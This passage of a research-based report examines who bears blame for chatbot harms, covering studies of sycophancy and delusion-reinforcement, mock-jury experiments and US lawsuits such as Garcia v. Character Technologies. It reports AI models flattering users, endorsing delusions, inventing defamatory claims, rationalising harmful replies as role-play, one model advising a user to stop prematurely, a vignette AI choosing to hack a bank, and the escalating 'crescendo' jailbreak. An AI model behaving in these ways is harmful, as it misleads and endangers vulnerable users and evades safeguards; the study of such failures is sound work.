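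The people in the logs are also far from typical, because the researchers looked for users who had come to harm. Many others may have had similar conversations without being harmed. Anthropic's study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for conversations on Claude.ai that might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Severe potential to distort people's value judgements, such as when they let the model decide what is right, was rarer. The study found lower rates of actual harm of this kind, but it may have missed some cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice do not always tell the chatbot.

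Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, call Anthropic's figure comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Nicholls and colleagues warn that the definitions are broad and that neither figure shows how many of these users were already ill.

### Experiments with flattering replies

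Experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide which replies people see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested how sycophantic 11 leading models were, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum voters had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

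The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models and another much less so.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
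|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

These effects hardly changed when the researchers took account of participants' personality, age and attitudes to AI, so they are not limited to unusually gullible people. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. When developers train models on such preferences, users collectively push chatbots towards flattery that may later mislead individual users. No single user controls that process, and developers do not have to follow the ratings.

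This is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people think, but it doesn't show that flattery causes delusions or injuries. The quarrels were fairly minor, the conversations were short, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did. It would be unethical to run the same experiment by trying to make people delusional, so the nearest substitute is to change the replies and see how a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (2026) did this by making the AI's replies depend on a running score of delusional language in the user's messages, which substantially weakened the escalation. But the study measured language, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have stayed well.

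### The same messages sent to different models

The clearest way to separate a user's contribution from a developer's is to send the same messages to several models. If one model encourages a delusion and another calmly questions it, the user's words cannot explain the difference. If all the models reply similarly, the user's steering may have been hard for any model to resist, or all the developers may have made the same mistake. Similar replies therefore do not show that any developer is blameless.

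*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) was an early test of this kind, with 16 scripted cases of twelve turns each. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues wrote a longer script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an imaginary man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins with questions about online privacy and gradually becomes psychotic. The researchers sent the script to 15 models in late 2025, and four trained psychology students rated each reply. They recorded when a model first treated the man's beliefs as a possible mental health problem. In a separate check, the researchers counted the days on which it advised him to talk to chatbots less or stop.

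| Model | First treated as a possible mental health problem | Days advising a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also never recognised the problem. Results varied widely within companies as well as between them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went along with the man for the whole month, while its successor recognised the problem within a week. A developer could therefore build a chatbot that responds much better to the same user.

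Recognising the problem sooner did not always lead to a better response. On day 3 the man had written only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised him to break off the conversation at that point, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. By contrast, GPT-5.1 Instant eventually recognised that the man was ill but never suggested that he step away from it, even though chatbots had become part of his delusion.

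Because the script is fixed, the imaginary man sends the same message on day 4 whether the chatbot has urged him to see a doctor or agreed that someone is watching him. This isolates the model's behaviour, but it also means the test can't measure the model's influence on the user. Each model also had only one conversation, so chance may have affected its result.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, asking each model to write the chatbot's next reply. The original replies had shown at least one kind of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, 86% of the time. The rate was 70% for one version of Grok 4.20, 50% for GPT-4o, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Every model tested showed some of these behaviours.

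Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was among the least likely to join in a delusion, but it discouraged harm only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. In some of its written reasoning, a larger Qwen model justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. These users meant what they wrote, though the assumption would be reasonable for many conversations on Character.AI.

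The original replies look worse partly because the researchers chose harmful excerpts. But GPT-4o had written most of those replies, and it did much better when it answered the same messages again. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or stored memories that the replay lacked. If so, testing the model alone could understate how harmful the replies are that people receive in actual use.

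In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model simulated a user drawn to conspiracies or grand theories. Half took place in the ChatGPT app and half through OpenAI's API, a connection that lets other software use a model without the app. In the app, GPT-4o flattered, escalated, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice about three times as much as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o did these things nearly twice as much as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help far less often. OpenAI had presented the app and API versions as the same model, so the difference probably comes from what the company adds around it. This is evidence that a platform contributes to a chatbot's behavior separately from the developer.

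Even GPT-5 was easy to mislead. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing messages while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if this were true.

These rankings can change quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 with tests from two months earlier, harmful behaviour had gone from about ten times as common as helpful behaviour to much rarer than it. The choice of script also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly in Sterna and colleagues' test and on Spiral-Bench, an earlier test with simulated users, but quite well with the different characters in *AI induced psychosis a shallow investigation*. A company or a plaintiff could pick whichever test suited their case. Much of this work depends on invented users, and *SimAI* (2026) acknowledges that its own simulations show how models behave, not what happens to real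 people.

### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and later tests support this. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before their excerpts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

A long conversation gives the model more text to adapt to, and people who attack models exploit this. In a "crescendo" attack, they start with harmless questions and escalate gradually, using the model's own replies to lead it towards something it would normally refuse. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a delusional user can weaken a safeguard in much the same way without trying to. A transcript that looks like a deliberate attack may therefore have an innocent explanation, which matters when a company accuses a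 user of misuse.

Some models avoid this decline. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 116-turn conversation, in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They compared each model's replies to test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly with the longer history. These two models often used the relationship built up with the man, and took responsibility for earlier replies so that he would not feel betrayed when they changed course.

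A long conversation can therefore help a model recognise danger as well as push it towards a harmful reply. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference between models in the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often near the start of a conversation and less as it went on, while GPT-5 suggested it more often towards the end. This weakens the excuse that a very long conversation caused a harmful reply, at least for companies that could have known how to do better when they released their model.

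### Replaying the medicine case

Investigators could use the same methods in the case of the man who said he was a pharmacist. They would send his messages many times to D's model with P's instructions, since a single reply might be a fluke, and then repeat the test with neutral instructions. If the praise mostly disappeared, P's instructions would be the likely source. If it remained, they could try other developers' models, and much less praise from those would point to D's training.

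To see how much the lie mattered, they could remove his claim to be a pharmacist and change nothing else. If D's model kept refusing to give him a schedule, the lie was probably decisive. They could then try the lie on other models. If most of those also believed him, either his steering was hard to resist or the developers shared a weakness. A careful pharmacist could help judge which.

None of this would show that the praise put him in hospital, because he might have stopped the medicine anyway. Investigators might learn from pharmacy records whether he had missed prescriptions before he installed the app, and from his family whether he had been wavering in the second week. Without such evidence, they could show that D or P had made a dangerous reply likely, but not that the reply changed what he did.

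## How people assign blame in experiments

Suppose investigators replayed the man's messages and found that P's instructions had produced most of the praise. In an American trial, a jury would often have to decide how much that counts against P, and its members may know little about philosophy or language models. Researchers have begun to ask ordinary people whom they blame when an AI system does harm. The answers depend heavily on who seems to have chosen the harmful act, and many people will blame the machine if it seems to have made the choice.

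### A bank theft in several versions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Carro and Lagnado recruited people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants read about a theft in which a widely used AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the theft, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the theft would have been without that party. They rated each party separately, so they could blame all of them fully.

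Across five studies, Carro and Lagnado changed what each party did. These are the average ratings for blame in the first four:

| Study | What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| 2 | User told AI to hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| 2 | User mentioned his ambitions, AI chose to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
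| 3 | AI told user to hack, and he did | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | AI told user to make money, user chose to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| 4 | User told AI to hack, developer had ignored a warning | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | User asked for money, developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When Henry asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", participants blamed it much more than him. When he told it to break into the accounts, they blamed him more. They also rated him as more of a cause of the theft than the AI that carried it out (82 against 62). This fits Hart and Honoré's view that we trace harm back to a free and deliberate choice. It also suggests that jurors may struggle to separate causation from blame, since a bad motive seems to make someone look like more of a cause.

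Henry's blame rating of 49 in the version where he asked for nothing is harder to explain. He had only told the AI that he had promising political projects and wanted campaign funds. The AI then reasoned that money would increase its own influence. Henry had done nothing obviously wrong, yet participants blamed him about as much as when he had asked the AI to make money. Perhaps they felt they ought to assign him some blame because they were given a scale for rating him.

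In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. This is the closest of the five to a chatbot case, because the AI's only contribution was what it told him. Participants gave Henry a blame rating of 87 for obeying the order to hack, the same as when he gave the order himself. They gave the AI 57 for giving it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction. This finding might favor chatbot companies, but Henry committed a crime against strangers, and participants might judge a man differently if he followed a chatbot's advice and hurt only himself.

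### When the developer is careless

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, Henry ordered the hack, and the developer had found in testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks but released it to beat its competitors. In the other, Henry asked only for money, and the developer had not done enough safety testing. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions.

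The developer's carelessness reduced Henry's blame only when his request was innocent. His blame rating was then 36, compared with 50 in the second study, while the AI's did not change significantly. When he had ordered the hack, his blame did not change. The paper's abstract reports the reduction for users without limiting it to innocent requests. For chatbots, proof that a company skipped its tests might make people more forgiving of a user who unintentionally ended up in a harmful conversation, but probably not of one who set out to do harm.

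The evidence for that reduction is fairly weak. It comes from comparing participants in two separate studies, who read somewhat different stories. In the later story, Henry left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it. That should have made him look worse, so the fall in his rating is surprising, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

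Blaming users may also help a company less than it hopes. The developer's rating was 78 when Henry was malicious and 82 when he was not, a difference that could be due to chance. X's safety team said that people who made sexual images with Grok were deliberately working round its safeguards. If people reacted to that statement as participants did to the bank theft, it would make them angrier with the users but not much less angry with the company.

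The two versions also differed in how much the developer knew. On most accounts of blame, knowingly releasing a dangerous product is worse than failing to test it, but participants did not blame the knowing developer more. They may have thought both acts equally bad, or Henry's malice may have drawn some attention away from the developer that knew.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame for asking the AI to make money fell to 28, although his request had not changed. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over the extra parts. A user's lawyer might therefore benefit from describing a chatbot to the jury as separate parts.

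Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against a responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible even when the AI acted on its own. But the results show only that many people think someone is to blame, as Matthias would have expected, not that anyone met the conditions for deserving blame.

### Blaming companies, models and users for chatbot replies

A theft by an AI agent is very different from a conversation that goes wrong. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) reports a study in which 321 participants judged the outcomes of joint decisions by a person and an AI, either as the person involved or as an observer. They tended to give the AI more of the responsibility, as participants did when Henry's request was innocent. Some outcomes were good, so the overall result mixes credit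 with blame.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied situations closer to those in the court cases. They interviewed 34 people about eleven short chatbot conversations based on real incidents, each with a manipulative and a neutral version of the chatbot's reply. In one, a user writes that they have stopped taking their medicine and are on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply begins "I'm so proud of you", and the neutral one recommends talking to a healthcare provider. One participant found the praise heart-warming at first, then felt deceived after seeing the safer reply, which a real user shown the praise would normally not see.

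Participants' views on who was responsible depended on the kind of manipulation:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Company | Model | User | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave dubious academic references | 11 | 13 | 2 | not given |

Six people held the user responsible when the chatbot flattered someone excessively. One of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

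Shi and colleagues found that people tended to blame the company when they saw a reply as deliberate manipulation, and the model or the user when the reply seemed normal. This can let companies off too easily, because a company can test for invented references, which look like a malfunction, as well as for a false claim to hold a licence, which looks like a trick. People may also not blame the developer for flattery because it seems polite, even when the developer's own training encouraged it. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", so warnings may protect a company's reputation even if they do little to protect users.

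All 34 participants were under 30, and many were studying computing or design. The interviewers gave the model, the company and the user as examples of who might be responsible, which may have made blaming a model seem more natural.

Some people are more willing than others to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) combined three studies of harmful decisions by algorithms and found that participants placed a lot of blame on both developers and users. How fair or harmful the decision was had little or no effect on how much they blamed the machine. Whether they thought AI systems could deserve blame mattered much more. Two juries could therefore hear the same evidence and disagree about how much to blame the model because their members already held different beliefs about AI.

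### Which apologies people prefer

People who blame a chatbot may also want it to apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, who argued that chatbots cannot really apologise, joined a larger team to study which chatbot apologies people prefer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. It suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked solving problems, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. The apologies were rote, expressed sympathy, or explained the cause of the error.

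Participants generally preferred explanations, though they favoured sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented article. In the career case, the chatbot explained that stereotypes in its training data had caused the mistake. That suggests the developer was at fault for choosing the data, but the chatbot also referred to "my biased assumption", as if the fault were its own. People may find such an explanation satisfying even if it is false, and chatbots' explanations of how they work are unreliable.

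The study doesn't show that anyone would accept a chatbot's apology for a serious injury. The mistakes were small, the chatbot always corrected them, and Alice always ended up satisfied. Participants also chose between apologies without saying whether they would have preferred one from the company.

### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

A jury dividing fault in percentages cannot blame everyone fully, and American courts do not allow it to assign a share to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives the blame that people would otherwise put on the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases involving a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company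 that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them gave it 65% for deleting the business data and put no separate blame on the company. For this participant, blaming the AI apparently reduced the company's blame, although Noh argues that blaming a model need not reduce anyone else's.

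Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 of their verdicts. When they removed the AI, they moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both in 71 of these verdicts, rather than all of it to the company. Some of these changes may only reflect arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion raises the victim's percentage even if the participant thinks no worse of the victim. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this and still found that extra blame had moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts.

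One participant's verdict on the leaked manuscript shows how large the effect can be:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Verdict without the AI | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

The company's share of the blame fell when its product was no longer counted among the parties at fault. In many chatbot cases the user is also the victim, so blame that shifts to the user or the victim falls on the same person, whose share here would have risen from 45% to 70%. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why people shift blame this way, but they point out that the law could prevent it by treating the AI like an employee, whose whole share of fault passes to the employer.

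In the last round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the money each party paid or received. They rarely moved a share across a threshold where the compensation changed sharply. Those who did gave reasons other than the money, such as a new assumption about the facts, so jurors' stated reasons for a verdict may not be their actual reasons.

People seem to be better at deciding who is more to blame than at assigning each party a share of the blame. Before dividing the fault, the mock jurors answered questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. In the second round, a party with more of the duty and ability than another received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. This pattern is close to Floridi's idea of weighting responsibility by how easily each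 party could have prevented the harm. But when two parties had the same duties and abilities, the jurors gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

### Why popular judgement does not settle who deserves blame

These findings matter to anyone who has to persuade a jury, and to politicians who answer to the same public. They would also matter a great deal if people were responsible simply because others hold them responsible. Even then, someone would have to explain why Henry deserves less blame when a researcher describes the AI as two parts, or why a victim is more at fault when the researcher removes the AI from the list, though neither person's conduct has changed. Judgements that shift for such reasons are poor evidence of what anyone deserves, however many people share them.

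The experiments are most useful for predicting how a dispute would go. In the medicine case, lawyers for D and P would say that the man lied to defeat a safeguard, which makes him look like the Henry who ordered the hack. His own lawyer would compare him to the Henry who only wanted money, saying that he wanted to get off a medicine and a chatbot encouraged him for three weeks. Both descriptions are true, and the verdict might depend on which one the jurors saw as the main story.

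None of the experiments tested a case quite like the man's. Henry never lied to the AI or argued with a refusal, and he had no long relationship with it. The participants also judged alone from short written accounts, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. A better experiment would give groups of mock jurors the man's full conversation, varying whether it included his false claim to be a pharmacist and whether it included the three weeks of praise. It could also tell some groups that P's staff had seen a warning, to test how much the staff's knowledge affects blame once jurors have read the lie.

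## How courts and statutes divide liability

Jurors must follow the judge's instructions on what the injured person has to prove and, in most American states, on how to divide fault into percentages. Courts worked out most of these rules in cases about cars, machinery and unsafe buildings, and are now applying them to chatbots.

### What the injured person has to prove

If the man who said he was a pharmacist sued P for negligence, he would have to show that P owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused him harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, put the test for carelessness as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution and

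*B* < *p* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss. Suppose monitoring software would cost P $200,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a million-dollar injury from 60% to 10%. It would save an expected $500,000 a year, so P would be careless to do without it. Jurors rarely calculate like this, but the formula shows how close negligence is to Voinea and colleagues' account, in which a company is to blame if it could have foreseen a harm and reasonably reduced the risk.

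Strict liability for a design defect depends on the product rather than the company's conduct. Under California's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. Many other states require the injured person to show that a safer design was feasible. In practice, California's second test is close to negligence, since both depend on what a better design would have cost. It also resembles the weighted version of Floridi's rule, under which a party's responsibility depends on how easily it could have prevented the harm.

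To prove causation, the injured person must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct or, in California, that the conduct was a substantial factor in it. The connection must also be close enough for liability to be fair. A later event can break that connection, especially someone's free and deliberate act, as Hart and Honoré thought. American courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act but made exceptions, for example when the defendant had the person in its care or had caused an illness that took away the person's self-control. Families suing chatbot companies over a suicide have to fit their cases into exceptions like these or persuade courts to widen them.

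Misuse by the user rarely defeats a product claim outright. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so should be considered the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI has to meet that standard to win outright on its misuse defence in the Raine case. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages a company pays, through comparative fault.

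### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose the man's losses come to $1,000,000, and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to him, 50% to P and 20% to D. Under comparative fault, he cannot recover his own 30%, which leaves $700,000. States differ on how much of that each company can be made to pay. Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $700,000 from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover the other's share.

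| | Proportional liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| P owes the man | $500,000 | Up to $700,000 |
| D owes the man | $200,000 | Up to $700,000 |
| The man receives if both can pay | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| The man receives if P is bankrupt | $200,000 | $700,000, all from D |

The choice between proportional liability and joint and several liability matters most when one company cannot pay, which could well happen if the platform is a small companion app. The injured person bears that loss under proportional liability, while the other company bears it under joint and several liability. Proportional liability resembles the weighted shares of responsibility that Germani and Spitale favour. Joint and several liability is the closest the law comes to Floridi's idea that each agent is fully responsible. But a court must first find each company liable, whereas Floridi would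 start by assuming everyone in the network is responsible.

Suppose instead that the user harmed someone else with a chatbot's help, and the same percentages apply. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole $1,000,000 from D or P, including the user's $300,000 share. Under proportional liability, she would have to collect that $300,000 from the user, who may have no money.

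California mixes the two systems. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost pay, but each is liable only for its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If $400,000 of the man's loss were economic and P were bankrupt, D would owe 70% of that ($280,000) plus 20% of the remaining $600,000 ($120,000), or $400,000 in all. California courts make an exception for strict liability, under which companies that helped bring the same defective product to market remain jointly liable for both kinds of loss. If a court treated D's model as part of P's defective app, D would owe $700,000.

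Florida uses proportional liability, but since 2023 it has barred most injured people from recovering anything if they were more than half at fault. A man with $1 million in damages and 51% of the fault would receive $490,000 in California and nothing in Florida. This makes one result from the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues more worrying. After learning that an AI cannot bear fault, one participant raised the combined share of the user and the victim from 45% to 70%. If the user and the victim had been the same person, that change would have cut a $550,000 award to $300,000 in California and to nothing in Florida.

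Courts judge a child's fault against the conduct of a careful child of the same age and experience. They have traditionally compared mentally ill adults to a healthy person, though some courts make allowances when the ill person is the one who was hurt. A court could therefore assign the man in the medicine case more fault than he morally deserves.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot injury concerns Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy who began using Character.AI in April 2023, at age 14. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts that he talked mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, under several invented names. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected that social media was the cause. He died by suicide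 in February 2024. Shortly before his death, he wrote to one of the characters about coming home to it, and it urged him to come.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, and left to start their own company after Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google later supplied the new company with computing power and, in August 2024, rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model. Judge Anne Conway had to take these allegations as true when she decided, on 21 May 2025, whether the case could continue.

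Character Technologies argued that its app was a service that delivers ideas, and that product liability does not cover ideas. Courts have often accepted such arguments. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a case in which a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing. The court held that the game was not a product for this purpose because the alleged harm came from its expressive content. A Florida court did treat the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because that claim concerned how the app worked.

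Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) reports that the alleged defects included characters that imitated human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content and no way to report problems. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

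The distinction is clear for a missing age check but much less so for a character's manner. A developer that trains a model to be affectionate has made a design choice, but users see that choice only in the model's affectionate sentences. In the medicine case, the man's lawyer would probably focus on P's instruction to be encouraging and its lack of monitoring rather than on the words of praise. The ruling therefore favours accounts based on the decision behind a reply, such as Hilbert's comparison of training to setting the odds of a die.

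The court also allowed that a user's steering of the chatbot may matter, but did not say how much. It noted that user-created characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and that the influence of a user's own persona is uncertain. Sewell was role-playing, as the app invited him to, and several of the alleged defects would have existed whatever he typed.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let the claims against it proceed on two grounds. Garcia had alleged that Google helped integrate its technology into the app, which could make it liable as a component maker. She had also alleged that Google's internal research showed the dangers of the underlying model. If that is true, a jury could infer that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, and find Google liable for aiding and abetting. A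 supplier's liability can depend on its technical contribution or on what it knew, much as D's blame in the medicine case depends on whether it had found the weakness in its model.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. This reasoning matters in other cases involving children, because a parent might act on a warning that a teenager would ignore.

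The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. Conway declined to rule, so early in the case, that the chatbot's replies count as speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, reported that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway left that question open. In its account of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE objects that she gave the issue only "a cursory analysis".

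The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on mostly undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, writes that it remains unsettled whether chatbots are products or services, what causes a particular suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' output. He thinks it does. If courts agree, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the chatbot's words met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

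### Walters v. OpenAI and the value of a warning

Two days before the Garcia ruling, OpenAI won a defamation suit filed by the radio host Mark Walters. In 2023 a journalist had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT falsely stated that Walters had defrauded the group and embezzled its money. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings that some of ChatGPT's information might be wrong and did not publish the claim.

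Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit. She found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and the journalist's own reasons for doubt. She also found no negligence. Because Walters was a public figure, he could not win without showing "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason as relying on an expert's evidence, which Walters had not tried to rebut, that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", meaning false statements that a model makes up.

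AEI (2025) approves of the outcome because it rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. AEI adds that Walters would have had a better case against a newspaper that printed the claim. This resembles the credit–blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues describe, in which a person who publishes generated text becomes responsible for checking it.

The actual-malice rule also creates something like Matthias's responsibility gap in law. A chatbot can invent an accusation that no employee has read, so nobody at the company knows it is false. A complaint from the victim can close the gap by alerting the company to the problem. Walters had little harm to be compensated for, because the only person who read the accusation doubted it.

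The ruling would help a company much less in the medicine case. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes gives readers a reason to check facts, but it does little to counter three weeks of encouragement, because encouragement isn't a factual claim. The journalist was also a professional reading a summary of a public document. A sick man who has come to think of a chatbot as a friend would find it much harder to discount its replies.

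In July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed past an early challenge. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". Her decision is consistent with Cason's earlier ruling because she decided only that Starbuck could try to prove his case, while Cason ruled after both sides had produced evidence.

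### The cases against OpenAI

The coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, including the Raine family's, could answer some of the questions that the Garcia settlement left open. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. A lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* is particularly interested in how juries will divide fault between companies and users, because that question is untested in this kind of case.

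If the Raine case reaches a verdict, a California jury could find OpenAI liable and also assign Adam some of the fault, which would reduce his parents' damages. Evidence that he got round OpenAI's safeguards could therefore help the company even if it doesn't prove he was solely to blame. But the jury would have to compare him with a careful 16-year-old in his circumstances, and OpenAI's knowledge of his earlier messages would count against it.

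Other courts have so far mostly decided where and when cases will go ahead. In April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because related state cases would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Emma v. Google* (2026), published by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot, which a 13-year-old girl used on a school laptop, told her that she had severe psychological disorders and helped her plan her suicide. The lawyers say that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it and that neither her school nor her parents received an alert. Her parents are suing over the chatbot's design and lack of warnings, and under California's new law on companion chatbots. Law360's *Google Sued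 Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to federal court.

### When the user attacks someone else

In the lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the chatbot's user is the accused gunman. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued him and OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, gave him information that he used in planning, and had no proper way of passing dangerous conversations to a human. Her claims include negligence, product defects and negligent entrustment, a doctrine that courts apply to people who give something dangerous to someone unfit to have it. Another suit, the *Madison Askins complaint*, alleges that OpenAI had cut safety testing to release its models sooner.

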